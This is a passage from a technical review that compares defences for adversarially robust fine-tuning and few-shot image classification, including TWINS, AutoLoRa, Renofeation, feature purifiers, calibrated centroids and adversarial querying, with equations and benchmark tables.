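All these runs already included a simpler precaution, which was to keep batch normalisation values from the source model. Batch normalisation layers subtract a running mean from each internal value, divide by a running standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift. In most software the mean and standard deviation keep updating on new images even when the developer has frozen the weights. In plain fine-tuning of the last eight blocks, fixing the learned scales and shifts raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 14.36% to 17.41%. Also keeping the source's means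 and standard deviations in the frozen layers raised it to 18.54%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points overall. Keeping the source means and standard deviations also makes sense with 25 beetle photographs, because estimates from so few images would be noisy.

### Penalties in adversarial fine-tuning

Feature distillation seems less useful when the model already trains on attacked target images. *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adversarially fine-tuned a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 and penalised the distance between its current and original features on the attacked images. This limits the drift term that the clean penalty does not constrain. The added penalty improved neither clean nor robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech-256, it raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy.

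Liu and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too strong and got in the way of learning the new task. That can't be the whole explanation, because their search included strengths as low as 0.00001, and a weak enough penalty changes nothing. Random variation between runs may account for some of the loss.

TWINS, their alternative, preserves the source's normalisation statistics instead of its features. Two copies of the network share all their weights but normalise differently. The frozen copy keeps the means and standard deviations from pre-training, and the adaptive copy computes them from target images. Each batch of attacked images is split into halves, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and the loss is

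$$\sum_{i\in B_1}L(\theta_a,\tilde x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\in B_2}L(\theta_f,\tilde x_i,y_i)$$

where $\theta_a$ is the adaptive copy and $\theta_f$ the frozen one. The shared weights must therefore classify attacked images under both sets of statistics. Only the adaptive copy makes predictions after training.

The next table gives averages over three runs, with clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

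| Target | Training images | Adversarial fine-tuning | With TWINS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 89.81 / 47.56 | 91.56 / 48.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 69.02 / 24.93 | 70.95 / 26.06 |
| Caltech-256 | about 27,500 | 75.31 / 43.39 | 76.92 / 42.43 |
| Stanford Dogs | 12,000 | 59.50 / 11.90 | 65.25 / 13.95 |
| CUB | 5,994 | 65.51 / 23.25 | 67.89 / 21.89 |

Clean accuracy rises on every dataset, but the effect on robust accuracy is mixed. Liu and colleagues report an average robust accuracy gain of 1.21 points, using the better of two runs for each method. The gain is only about 0.5 points when averaged over three runs. Robust accuracy falls on CUB, which has about 30 images per class, the fewest of the five datasets.

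Choosing a robust backbone improves robustness far more than adding this penalty. When Liu and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned ResNet-50 on CUB, accuracy under PGD-10 was 26.60% with a robust backbone and 19.68% with a naturally trained one.

Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, found that the clean and adversarial parts of the loss push the backbone in nearly unrelated and sometimes opposed directions, which makes training unstable. This is why their method gives clean images a LoRA branch of their own. For each image it minimises

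$$\lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{CE}}(h_b(x),y)+(1-\lambda_1)L_{\mathrm{CE}}(h(\tilde x),y)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(\tilde x),h_b(x)\big)$$

Here $h_b$ is the prediction through the branch and $h$ is the prediction through the backbone alone. The last term penalises disagreement between the prediction for the attacked image and the branch's prediction for the clean one, so it constrains predictions rather than features. The developer discards the branch after training.

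Xu and colleagues tested it on six target datasets, ranging from 2,760 texture images in 57 classes to the 50,000 images of CIFAR. With a robust ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy was 0.7 to 2.0 points higher than with TWINS, and clean accuracy was 0.2 to 1.1 points lower. On CUB, robust accuracy rose from 15.95% to 16.62%. These robustness gains are more consistent than those of TWINS but still small.

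A consistency penalty can also compare two altered versions of the same image. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, make two random variants by cropping, recolouring and similar changes, attack each one separately, and penalise the difference between the two predictions. For variants $T_1(x)$ and $T_2(x)$ with attacks $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the penalty is

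$$\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(h(T_1(x)+\delta_1)\,\|\,h(T_2(x)+\delta_2)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. In an experiment that trained a network from scratch on all of CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 55.18% to 56.38%. Applying the same penalty to variants that had not been attacked lowered that accuracy to 53.11%, though clean accuracy rose by almost three points. Making predictions stable under ordinary changes therefore doesn't make them stable under attack. Since the experiment involved neither transfer nor scarce labels, it gives little indication of how much the penalty would help with the beetles.

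### When closeness to the source helps the attacker

Keeping a model close to its source helps only if the source is hard to attack. *Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) studies fine-tuned versions of naturally trained ImageNet networks. The attacker knows the public source network but not the fine-tuned classifier, and alters an image so that one of the source network's features takes an extreme value. The perturbation budget is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 (102/255), much larger than in the experiments above.

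Feature distillation makes this attack more effective. Renofeation instead starts from random weights and uses distillation only to recover the source's knowledge:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(h(x),y)+\lambda\sum_l\big\|f_l(x,\theta)-f_l(x,\theta_0)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $f_l$ is the output of layer *l* and $\theta_0$ denotes the public weights. Two sources of noise keep the copy from becoming too exact. Dropout randomly switches off 10% of the feature channels during training, and weight averaging combines many versions of the network from late in training.

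The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on the bird dataset, with about 30 training images for each of 200 species.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Correct predictions that the attack overturns |
|---|---|---|
| New head on frozen source | 67.02% | 96.47% |
| Full fine-tuning | 77.67% | 50.33% |
| Fine-tuning with feature distillation | 78.75% | 58.83% |
| Random start with feature distillation | 77.58% | 7.28% |
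| Renofeation | 79.03% | 3.41% |
| Random start, no transfer | 69.76% | 6.14% |

Across five datasets, Renofeation lowered the attack's average success rate from 74.27% under ordinary feature distillation to 6.87%. It works by making the fine-tuned model's behaviour harder to predict from the attacker's copy of the source model. It does not make the fine-tuned model's features stable, so it probably gives little protection against an attacker who can compute that model's gradients.

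### Do penalties help more when labels are scarce?

Having few labels could make a penalty more useful or less effective. A flexible model overfits easily with few labels, so limiting how much fine-tuning can change it should matter more. But a penalty that compares features on 25 photographs doesn't directly constrain the features of any other photograph, so it may fail when labels are few.

A network with a single linear layer shows when the second argument holds. Let its features be $z=Ax$, and let training start from the robust matrix $A_0$. Every gradient step on image $x_i$ changes *A* only along the direction of that image. After training on *n* images, the total change is

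$$A-A_0=\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\,x_i^\top$$

for some vectors $u_i$. If an attack δ is at right angles to all the training images, then $(A-A_0)\delta=0$, and the new layer responds to it exactly as the robust one did. If the penalty also forces the features of every training image to stay exactly where they were, *A* has to equal $A_0$. A penalty on just 25 images can then protect the features everywhere, because those images are also the only ones that could have changed the layer.

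In practice the penalty allows small movements, which can be enough to do harm. To separate two nearly identical photographs, the layer must amplify the slight difference between them, and an attacker can then exploit that difference. In a deep network, a change made for one image can also alter the features of very different images. The argument fails completely for a network that starts from random weights, because it differs from the source in ways that training on these images doesn't affect.

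Chin and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. Feature distillation on the same 6,000 bird images left a model vulnerable to the source-based attack if it started from the source weights, but much less so if it started from random ones. They give the same explanation, that distillation makes two networks alike only on the training images, which are scarce. On photographs of human actions, however, the attack still overturned about 61% of correct predictions when the model started from random weights, so the penalty clearly had some effect beyond the training images.

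Only Chen et al. and Chin et al. report testing these penalties with different numbers of target images. Chen et al. fine-tuned on 50%, 20% and 10% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500, 1,000 and 500 images per class. CARTL had the best clean accuracy at every size. It also had a clear lead in robust accuracy at the two larger sizes, but this shrank to a slight lead over plain fine-tuning of the same layers at 500 images per class. Feature distillation did worst at all three sizes. Even the smallest training set had 5,000 labels, 200 times as many as the beetle collection.

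Chin and colleagues reduced each of their datasets to about two-thirds and one-third of its images. With all the bird images, Renofeation's clean accuracy was 9 points higher than that of training from scratch. With a third of them, about 10 per species, it was 36 points higher (61.75% against 26.10%). This supports the argument that a penalty helps more when labels are scarce, at least for clean accuracy, although dropout and weight averaging also contributed. Compared with distillation from the source weights, Renofeation was 0.3 points ahead with all the bird images and 1.7 points behind with a third of them. It lost ground to that method on four of the five datasets, as one would expect if fewer images capture the source's features less well.

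The smallest set in that experiment had about seven images for each of 102 kinds of flower, or about 670 labels in total. This was the closest to a few-shot test for any of these methods, but the attacker had no access to the finished model.

The overfitting argument also has limited support. When Liu and colleagues used adversarial fine-tuning, robust accuracy fell from its peak by 2.86 points by the end of training on CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class, but by only 0.48 points on CUB, which has about 30. TWINS reduced these falls to 0.52 and zero, but it had less overfitting to prevent on CUB, the smaller dataset. The difference may be due to the number of weight updates, which was about 23,000 on CIFAR-100 and about 2,800 on CUB. Several thousand updates on 25 photographs could still cause severe overfitting.

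Comparing current and original features doesn't require labels, so a developer short of images could also apply the penalty to unlabelled beetle photographs, or to crops and flips of the labelled ones. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) takes a similar approach for models that link images and text. It penalises the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and original models on simulated unfamiliar images, and adds a consistency penalty for altered ones. The method is meant to improve robustness to new kinds of image, not to attacks, so its good results don't show that the idea would work here.

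### Choosing the strength with few labels

The best penalty strength, λ, varies with the target. In Shafahi and colleagues' transfer to CIFAR-10, λ = 0.005 kept all the robustness of the frozen backbone. When they transferred between two halves of CIFAR-100, each with 25,000 images, the same λ reduced robust accuracy from 15.86% to 10.52%, while λ = 0.01 gave 15.68%. Clean accuracy was five points above the frozen backbone's at λ = 0.01 and three points below it at λ = 0.1.

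Researchers normally choose a penalty's strength by testing many values on labelled images held out from training. Liu and colleagues tested 120 combinations of five learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and six values of λ. On CUB, they compared these combinations on the 5,794 labelled images outside the training set. That is almost as many as the 5,994 they trained on, so the method needed more labelled data than the size of the training set suggests.

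With one beetle photograph of each species held out, a single mistake changes the measured accuracy by 20 points. Rotating the held-out photographs so that all 25 are tested helps, but at 50% accuracy the standard error is still about 10 points. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy differed by about two points between λ = 0.0025 and λ = 0.005. At the robust accuracy measured there, reducing the standard error to one point would take about 1,400 attacked images.

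AutoLoRa avoids part of the search by setting its weights from *a*, the branch's accuracy on the clean training images:

$$\lambda_1=1-a,\qquad\lambda_2=6a$$

Early in training, *a* is low and the branch mainly learns the task. As *a* rises, the weight shifts to the attacked images. With 25 photographs, the branch could memorise all of them within a few steps. This would set λ₁ to 0 and λ₂ to 6 before the branch had learned anything that applied to new beetles.

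Xu and colleagues call the method parameter-free, but it still needs labelled images to adjust the learning rate. It holds out 5% of the training data for this, which would be about one beetle photograph. For each method, they also report the version of the network with the best PGD-10 accuracy on the test set, but no developer could choose a version this way in practice.

A developer could instead choose the penalty strength λ on source data, by drawing many small tasks from classes with plenty of labels and keeping the value that works best on average. This needs no target labels, but the best λ changes from one transfer to another, so the chosen value may not suit a very different target. Measuring how far attacks move the features of unlabelled target photographs would help detect a penalty that is too weak.

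If neither is possible, it is safer to use a strong penalty or freeze the backbone. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.005 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy by six points and did not reduce robust accuracy. Lowering λ to 0.001 removed 13 of the 17.6 points of robust accuracy but raised clean accuracy by seven points, so choosing λ by clean accuracy alone would have produced the least robust model of the three.

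## Do feature-level defences learned on other classes carry over?

A developer who can't reliably tune a defence on 25 beetle photographs can train it on the base classes instead and then freeze it.

Such a defence may not carry over to new classes. An attack shifts an image's features towards a wrong class. During training, the wrong classes are other base classes, so the defence may learn to correct a shift from one breed of dog towards another. On the new task, the shift might be from one beetle species towards another. If the two shifts point in different directions in feature space, the correction the defence learned will be wrong for the new task.

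### Three modules trained on the base classes

Dong and colleagues adversarially train a network on the 64 base classes of Mini-ImageNet and add three modules. One is a small classifier that takes the features of an image and predicts whether the image was clean or attacked. If *f* is the backbone and *q* gives the small classifier's probabilities, its loss is

$$L_{\text{aware}}=-\log q_{\text{clean}}\big(f(x)\big)-\log q_{\text{attacked}}\big(f(x+\delta)\big)$$

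The backbone also trains on this loss, so its features have to preserve some trace of the attack. Dong and colleagues argue that features that reflect how an attack changes an image generalise better to new classes, though this seems an odd property to want in a robust backbone.

The feature purifier is a small network *p* that takes in features and outputs corrected ones. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{pur}}=\big\|p(f(x))-f(x)\big\|^2+\big\|p(f(x+\delta))-f(x)\big\|^2$$

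The first term stops the purifier from altering features that were already clean, and the second pulls the features of an attacked image back to those of the clean one. Suppose an attack raises a feature from 3 to 5. Subtracting 2 from that feature in every image would fix the attacked image but lower the clean image's value from 3 to 1. The purifier therefore has to tell attacked features from clean ones, which should be easier if the backbone preserves a trace of the attack.

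The remaining module isn't a feature-level defence. It reweights adversarial training so that images which are easy to attack count for more:

$$w(x)=\frac12\cdot\frac{1+\tanh(4-10\,t/T)}{2}+\frac12\cdot\frac{v}{v_{\max}}$$

Here *t* is the number of attack steps needed to change the prediction, *T* = 7 is the number of steps in the attack, *v* is the rise in the loss, and $v_{\max}$ is the largest rise in the batch. An image whose prediction changes after one step and whose loss rises the most gets a weight of almost 1. An image whose prediction changes only at the seventh step, and whose loss rises a fifth as much, gets about 0.1.

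The full loss is the reweighted adversarial loss plus $0.5\,L_{\text{aware}}+0.3\,L_{\text{pur}}$. After training, the developer discards the small classifier and the 64-class head but keeps the backbone and the purifier. On a new task, the model uses the same nearest-average head as ProtoNet. The test attack passes through the purifier as well as the backbone.

### How much the modules add

Dong and colleagues tested every combination of modules on five-way Mini-ImageNet tasks, using a ResNet-12 and PGD-20 attacks at ε = 8/255. The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent, with a range where several combinations have the same number of modules.

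| Modules | 1 image per class (5 labels) | 5 images per class (25 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.59 / 29.13 | 60.65 / 47.41 |
| Any one | 41.26–42.94 / 30.06–31.24 | 61.77–62.02 / 48.32–48.78 |
| Any two | 43.90–45.34 / 33.94–34.46 | 62.42–63.94 / 49.22–50.09 |
| All three | 45.81 / 35.18 | 64.60 / 50.71 |

Together, the modules add 6.1 points of robust accuracy with five labels and 3.3 with 25. Reweighting accounts for only part of this gain. With five labels, every pair of modules adds at least 4.8 points, so the small classifier and the purifier must provide most of the gain without reweighting. With 25 labels, the two feature-level modules add between 1.8 and 2.7 points.

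With five labels, combining the modules gains 6.1 points, more than the 4.9-point sum of their separate gains. This fits the idea that the small classifier makes purification easier, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation. With 25 labels, the separate gains sum to 3.6 points, slightly more than the combined gain.

Clean accuracy also rose, by 5.2 points with five labels and 4.0 with 25, which accounts for much of the improvement under attack. With 25 labels, 78.2% of correct predictions survived the attack without the modules and 78.5% with them, so correct predictions were about as easy to overturn as before. With five labels, the surviving share rose from 72% to 77%, so the modules also improved resistance to attack.

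### Moving to a different dataset

The novel classes in that test came from the same collection as the base classes. A beetle collection probably differs more from the base classes, so a test across datasets is more relevant. Dong and colleagues trained a backbone on Mini-ImageNet and tested it on CIFAR-FS, then did the reverse. They left out the purifier, which works only with features of a fixed size, and compared backbones trained with and without the small classifier.

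| Training → test dataset | Target labels | Without the small classifier | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet → CIFAR-FS | 5 | 44.13 / 33.05 | 44.65 / 37.70 |
| Mini-ImageNet → CIFAR-FS | 25 | 61.53 / 46.85 | 61.76 / 52.72 |
| CIFAR-FS → Mini-ImageNet | 5 | 35.98 / 23.79 | 36.84 / 27.62 |
| CIFAR-FS → Mini-ImageNet | 25 | 52.56 / 35.11 | 53.72 / 40.40 |

Robust accuracy rises by 3.8 to 5.9 points, while clean accuracy rises by about one point at most, so better classification in general can't explain the gain in robustness. This gain is the best evidence that a feature-level defence learned on some classes can protect others.

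The result is also surprising. With 25 labels, the small classifier adds more than five points across datasets, whereas within Mini-ImageNet, adding a second module to any single module gained less than two. The backbone trained on Mini-ImageNet even matched the full method trained on CIFAR-FS, with 52.72% robust accuracy against 52.66%, although its clean accuracy was five points lower. In the experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, moving to new classes within a single dataset reduced robust accuracy by more than a third. An independent replication would be valuable before anyone relies on the cross-dataset gain. These tests left out the purifier, so there is no such evidence for it.

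Later work also tries to make the backbone more general. *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation of Similarity* (2024) trains one branch to compare images and another to recognise classes, and periodically merges their weights into a single model.

### Matching the features of clean and attacked images

Li and colleagues penalise differences between clean and attacked features, whereas the small classifier encourages them. They compare local descriptors, each a list of numbers describing one patch of the image. A 21-by-21 feature map gives 441 descriptors per photograph, or 11,025 for 25 photographs.

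The penalty needs this many descriptors because it uses a covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers in a descriptor vary and how they vary together. If each photograph gave only one list of 64 numbers, 25 photographs would produce a 64-by-64 matrix of rank 24 at most, which has no inverse. Using 11,025 descriptors makes the calculation possible, although they carry less information than independent ones would because descriptors from the same photograph resemble each other.

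Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of a clean image's descriptors, and let μ′ and Σ′ be those of the attacked version. $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance over all the support images in the task. The penalty is

$$(\mu-\mu')^\top\Sigma_S^{-1}(\mu-\mu')+\Big\|\Sigma_S^{-1/2}\,(\Sigma-\Sigma')\,\Sigma_S^{-1/2}\Big\|_F^2$$

where the last term adds up the squares of all the matrix's entries. Dividing by $\Sigma_S$ makes the penalty depend on the task. If descriptors had only one number, an attack might move its mean from 1 to 3 and its variance from 2 to 6. With a support variance of 4, the penalty is 2²/4 + (4/4)² = 2. With a support variance of 16, the same change costs only 0.31, because the task's own images already vary so much in that respect.

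Li and colleagues trained a four-layer network on small tasks drawn from the base classes of Mini-ImageNet. One of the penalties they tried was the squared difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked images. They tested on five-way tasks with 25 labels, using a single-step attack with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

| Penalty added to adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
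|---|---|---|
| None | 67.30% | 32.89% |
| On features | 68.22% | 32.91% |
| On predictions | 66.31% | 36.96% |
| On both | 67.27% | 37.34% |

The feature penalty alone raises clean accuracy by almost a point and leaves robust accuracy unchanged. Nearly all the robustness comes from the prediction penalty. When Li and colleagues trained and tested against PGD instead, adding the feature penalty to the prediction penalty raised robust accuracy by 0.20 points on Mini-ImageNet and lowered it by 0.05 points on novel classes from CIFAR-100.

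*Defensive Few-shot Learning* (2019), a later version of the same work, argues for a loose feature penalty. Forcing the features of an attacked image to equal those of the clean one may overfit the base classes, while matching only their distributions leaves room for classes that look different. The ablation supports this argument for clean accuracy but contradicts it for robustness, since the strict penalty on predictions raised robustness by four points and lowered clean accuracy by one.

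It may seem contradictory that one method gains from separating clean and attacked features and another from matching them. But a backbone can record an attack without confusing the classes. Suppose an attack adds a vector *s* to an image's features *z*, and that $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the averages of two classes. Then

$$\|z+s-p_A\|^2-\|z+s-p_B\|^2=\|z-p_A\|^2-\|z-p_B\|^2-2\,s^\top(p_A-p_B)$$

If *s* is perpendicular to $p_A-p_B$, the last term is zero, so the nearest average and the prediction stay the same, even though the small classifier can detect *s*. It is an open question whether this happens in the backbones Dong and colleagues trained.

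### Filters inside and in front of the network

Goldblum and colleagues tested defences that had worked with plentiful data and found that they helped little in few-shot learning. Feature denoising blocks, which combine a classical noise filter with a learned layer, sit between the layers of a network. They had helped to set robustness records on ImageNet in very large networks. Goldblum and colleagues added them to the small backbone of R2-D2, which they trained on attacked images from the base classes. With 25 labels on Mini-ImageNet, robust accuracy was 31.14% with a block in the best position they found and 31.52% without one. Clean accuracy also barely changed.

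Other defences clean the image before it reaches the classifier. DefenseGAN trains a generator to produce realistic pictures, then replaces each incoming image with the closest picture the generator can make. The super-resolution defence filters out noise, then uses another network to restore detail. Both could in principle protect a naturally trained classifier. The table shows their results on CIFAR-FS with 25 labels, under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255.

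| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural R2-D2 | 82.81% | 0.00% |
| With super-resolution | 35.15% | 23.00% |
| With DefenseGAN | 35.15% | 28.05% |
| R2-D2 trained on attacked base-class tasks | 69.25% | 44.80% |

DefenseGAN fails mainly because it greatly reduces clean accuracy. Its generator can't reproduce the details that distinguish the classes, so few predictions are correct even before the attack, although four-fifths of those survive it. (The identical clean accuracies for two different methods may be a misprint.) Both cleaning networks had trained on all of CIFAR-100, which includes the novel classes. Someone with 25 beetle photographs would have to use a generator that had seen few beetles or none, which would probably do worse. Goldblum and colleagues also note that stronger attacks have since broken DefenseGAN.

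### Borrowing from similar base classes

The defences described so far try to undo or resist the effect of an attack. Base classes can also help the new head place its decision boundaries better. Subramanya and Pirsiavash compared two ways to do this on a frozen robust ResNet-18. Both start from the features of a labelled image and the centres (average features) of the most similar base classes.

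One is the method, already mentioned, that fits a logistic regression to synthetic features and can halve robust accuracy. It estimates both a mean and a covariance for each new class, while the calibrated nearest centroid method uses only the mean. For a labelled image with features *z*, it computes

$$\mu=\frac{1}{m+1}\Big(z+\sum_{i\in S}\mu_i^{b}\Big)$$

where *S* contains the *m* base classes whose centres $\mu_i^b$ are closest to *z*. Subramanya and Pirsiavash use *m* = 2. With several labelled images per class, they calculate a centre for each image and average them. They take the square root of every feature beforehand, scale all centres and query features to length 1, and choose the class whose centre points most nearly in the same direction as the query.

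The two-species beetle example shows how this can help. The labelled photographs lay at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The first feature reflected the species, and the second reflected only the lighting. Robust accuracy was about 65% against an attack that could move features by up to 1.

Now suppose that the base classes closest to the photograph of A have centres at (3, 0) and (1, 0). Their lighting values are zero because each centre averages over many photographs. The calibrated centre of A is

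$$\frac{(2,2)+(3,0)+(1,0)}{3}=(2,\;0.67)$$

If B's neighbours mirror A's, its centre is (−2, −0.67). The boundary between the two centres runs where 3 times the first feature plus the second equals zero. A photograph of A with lighting *s* lies (6 + *s*)/√10 from it, which is more than 1 for every *s* between −2 and 2. Robust accuracy rises from 65% to 100%. (The example leaves out the square root, which requires features that aren't negative. Scaling makes no difference because the centres have equal lengths.)

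The next table gives the actual results on Mini-ImageNet, again under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255.

| Head | 5 labels | 25 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.63 / 19.56 | 61.35 / 30.63 |
| Synthetic features | 44.73 / 15.29 | 59.78 / 19.49 |
| Calibrated centroids | 44.98 / 21.38 | 61.30 / 33.41 |

Synthetic features and calibrated centroids have nearly the same clean accuracy, but their robust accuracies differ by 14 points with 25 labels. Both methods borrow from the base classes, so borrowing can't explain the difference. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suspect a bias towards clean data. This would be hard to correct because synthetic features don't come from images, so there are no pixels to attack and no attacked versions to train on.

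The estimated covariance may add to the problem. Suppose the class averages are (2, 0.2) and (−2, −0.2), and clean features have a standard deviation of 2 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. A logistic regression fitted to many samples weights each feature by the difference in means divided by the variance, so the second feature gets 40 times the weight of the first. Its error rate on clean data is 1.3%. An attack that can move the features by 0.5 easily changes the sign of the second feature, whose averages are only 0.2 from zero, and raises the error rate to 99%. A boundary equidistant from the two averages has an error rate of 16% on clean data and 22% under attack. The real difference between the two heads is much less extreme, but it has the same cause if attacks can move features a long way in directions where clean images hardly vary.

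Subramanya and Pirsiavash also found that calibrated centroids helped on the backbone they had trained for guaranteed robustness. On CIFAR-FS with five labels, verified accuracy rose from 21.79% with a linear head to 23.25%. A weak test attack can't explain this gain, because verified accuracy doesn't depend on an attack.

The method suits a developer with few labels because it needs no attacks on the target images and very little computation. It does need the base-class centres, so someone who downloads an ImageNet backbone would have to run ImageNet images through it first. It may also help less when the new classes are very similar to each other. If two beetle species have the same two nearest base classes, the borrowed parts cancel and the difference between their centres is

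$$\mu_A-\mu_B=\frac{z_A-z_B}{3}$$

This points in the same direction as the difference between the two original photographs, so calibration hasn't removed the effect of lighting. Calibrated centroids helped a good deal on CUB, even though its bird species are also very similar. But CUB's 100 base classes are all birds, so two new species are more likely to have different neighbours, whereas ImageNet has only a few kinds of beetle.

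### Do these defences help more when labels are scarcer?

Only two teams tested these methods with both 5 and 25 labels: Dong and colleagues, and Subramanya and Pirsiavash. The table gives the change in robust accuracy in percentage points, with the relative change in brackets.

| Change | Test dataset | 5 labels | 25 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three modules | Mini-ImageNet | +6.05 (21%) | +3.30 (7%) |
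| Small classifier, new dataset | CIFAR-FS | +4.65 (14%) | +5.87 (13%) |
| Small classifier, new dataset | Mini-ImageNet | +3.83 (16%) | +5.29 (15%) |
| Calibrated centroids | Mini-ImageNet | +1.82 (9%) | +2.78 (9%) |
| Calibrated centroids | CIFAR-FS | +6.15 (29%) | +7.53 (24%) |
| Calibrated centroids | CUB | +4.94 (18%) | +7.27 (20%) |
| Calibrated centroids | TieredImageNet | +2.37 (8%) | +4.34 (11%) |
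| Synthetic features | Mini-ImageNet | −4.27 (−22%) | −11.14 (−36%) |

The benefit of feature-level defences shows no consistent pattern with label scarcity. The results for the three modules suggest that these defences matter most when labels are scarcest, but no other row shows this clearly. In the other six rows with a gain, the improvement in points is larger with 25 labels than with five. The relative gain is about equal in three of those rows, larger with five labels in one, and larger with 25 in two. The synthetic features also do more harm with 25 labels, where there is more robustness to lose.

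Relative gains can also overstate the practical improvement. With five labels on Mini-ImageNet, calibrated centroids achieve a 9% relative gain in robust accuracy over the linear head, but this only raises accuracy from just below to just above 20%, which is what always giving the same answer would achieve.

Gains can be compared only within a paper, because the starting points differ so much. With ordinary adversarial training on the base classes of Mini-ImageNet, a frozen backbone and 25 labels, robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 was 47.41% for Dong and colleagues and 30.63% for Subramanya and Pirsiavash. Goldblum and colleagues got between 22.31% and 25.33% with three learners. The papers used different backbones and heads, and their starting accuracies differ by more than the gain from any defence in the table. The 50.71% that Dong and colleagues reached with all three modules therefore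 doesn't show that their modules work better than calibrated centroids, which reached 33.41% from a much lower start.

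## Is training on many small tasks better than ordinary adversarial training?

Most of the robust backbones described so far learned to distinguish all the base classes at once, although developers would use them on tasks with only five classes and 25 labels. Meta-learning instead trains a network on many small tasks so that it adapts well to a new one. Goldblum and colleagues proposed adversarial querying, which adds attacks to this training. Researchers disagree about whether it produces more robust models than ordinary adversarial training followed by fitting a new head.

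### How adversarial querying works

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a small task from the base classes, such as five of the 64 base classes of Mini-ImageNet, with five support images of each class and a separate set of query images.
2. Adapt the network to the clean support images. This is the inner loop. MAML takes ten gradient steps on all its weights, while R2-D2 keeps its backbone fixed and computes a new head.
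3. Attack the query images with PGD, using the gradients of the adapted network.
4. Change the weights the network had before it adapted, so that adapting from them gives a smaller loss on the attacked queries. This is the outer loop.

The next round starts from the new weights with a different task. The 64 base classes allow more than 7.6 million combinations of five, so training rarely repeats one. In symbols, the objective is

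$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(F_{A(\theta,S)},\,x+\delta,\,y\big)\right]$$

where *A*(θ, *S*) is the weights after adapting from θ to the support set *S*, and *F* is the network with those weights. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but uses θ itself in place of *A*(θ, *S*).

The fourth step has to work out how a change in the starting weights would change the adapted ones. Suppose a network has one weight θ, and adaptation moves it halfway towards the value *s* that suits the support set. The adapted weight is then (θ + *s*)/2. If the attacked query loss rises by 3 for each unit of the adapted weight, it rises by only 1.5 for each unit of θ, and the outer loop uses 1.5 as the gradient. MAML has to trace this effect back through all ten steps. R2-D2 avoids that because ridge regression has an exact solution:

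$$W=Z^\top\left(ZZ^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1}Y$$

Each row of *Z* holds the features of one support image, *Y* holds the labels, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. With 25 support images, the matrix to invert is only 25 by 25.

Adversarial querying with seven attack steps requires eight gradient computations per update, compared with one for clean training, but the measured slowdown was less than eightfold. Each epoch took 1.4 times as long as clean meta-learning for ProtoNet, 2.7 times for R2-D2 and 4.7 times for MetaOptNet.

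### Why the support images stay clean

The developer wants the network to classify attacked test images accurately after adapting to a few labelled images, and the loss on attacked query images measures this. Attacking only the support images would instead train the network for clean accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning. Attacking both sets is a reasonable alternative, but it doubles the number of attacks in training and slows adaptation to each new task.

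Goldblum and colleagues tested that alternative with MAML. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255, first when the trained model adapts to clean support images and then when it adapts to attacked ones.

| Benchmark | Images per class | Training attacks queries only | Training attacks queries and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 1 | 88.72 / 89.01 | 82.23 / 88.97 |
| Omniglot | 5 | 95.85 / 96.14 | 77.73 / 95.65 |
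| Mini-ImageNet | 1 | 17.90 / 17.87 | 19.07 / 19.14 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 5 | 23.07 / 23.29 | 22.55 / 23.03 |

Attacking the support images as well brings no useful gain. The model trained this way scores about a point higher on one-shot Mini-ImageNet, but both models score below the 20% they would get by always giving the same answer. On Omniglot, a network trained with attacked support images also needs them for each new task, and loses 18 points if the developer gives it five clean images per class instead.

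Adapting only the last layer worked better than adapting every weight. When Goldblum and colleagues restricted MAML to adapting the last layer, both in training and on new tasks, clean accuracy on Mini-ImageNet with 25 labels rose from 33.45% to 40.06% and robust accuracy from 23.07% to 25.15%.

ADML, the first robust variant of MAML, was originally tested only against a weak attack. Goldblum and colleagues retested it on the same benchmark with PGD-20. Their R2-D2 model with adversarial querying had higher clean and robust accuracy than ADML, but MAML with adversarial querying had 14 points less clean accuracy, so their description of adversarial querying as better on both measures does not hold for MAML.

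### The case for small tasks

To compare the two kinds of training, Goldblum and colleagues trained the backbone architecture of each few-shot learner with ordinary adversarial training, using PGD-7 attacks on all the base classes together. They then attached the learner's usual head. The table gives clean and robust accuracy with 25 labels.

| Head | Mini-ImageNet, ordinary | Mini-ImageNet, querying | CIFAR-FS, ordinary | CIFAR-FS, querying |
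|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 31.14 / 22.31 | 52.04 / 27.99 | 45.98 / 35.63 | 63.53 / 40.11 |
| R2-D2 | 39.13 / 25.33 | 57.87 / 31.52 | 53.26 / 33.33 | 69.25 / 44.80 |
| MetaOptNet | 50.23 / 22.45 | 60.71 / 28.08 | 60.72 / 35.11 | 71.07 / 43.79 |
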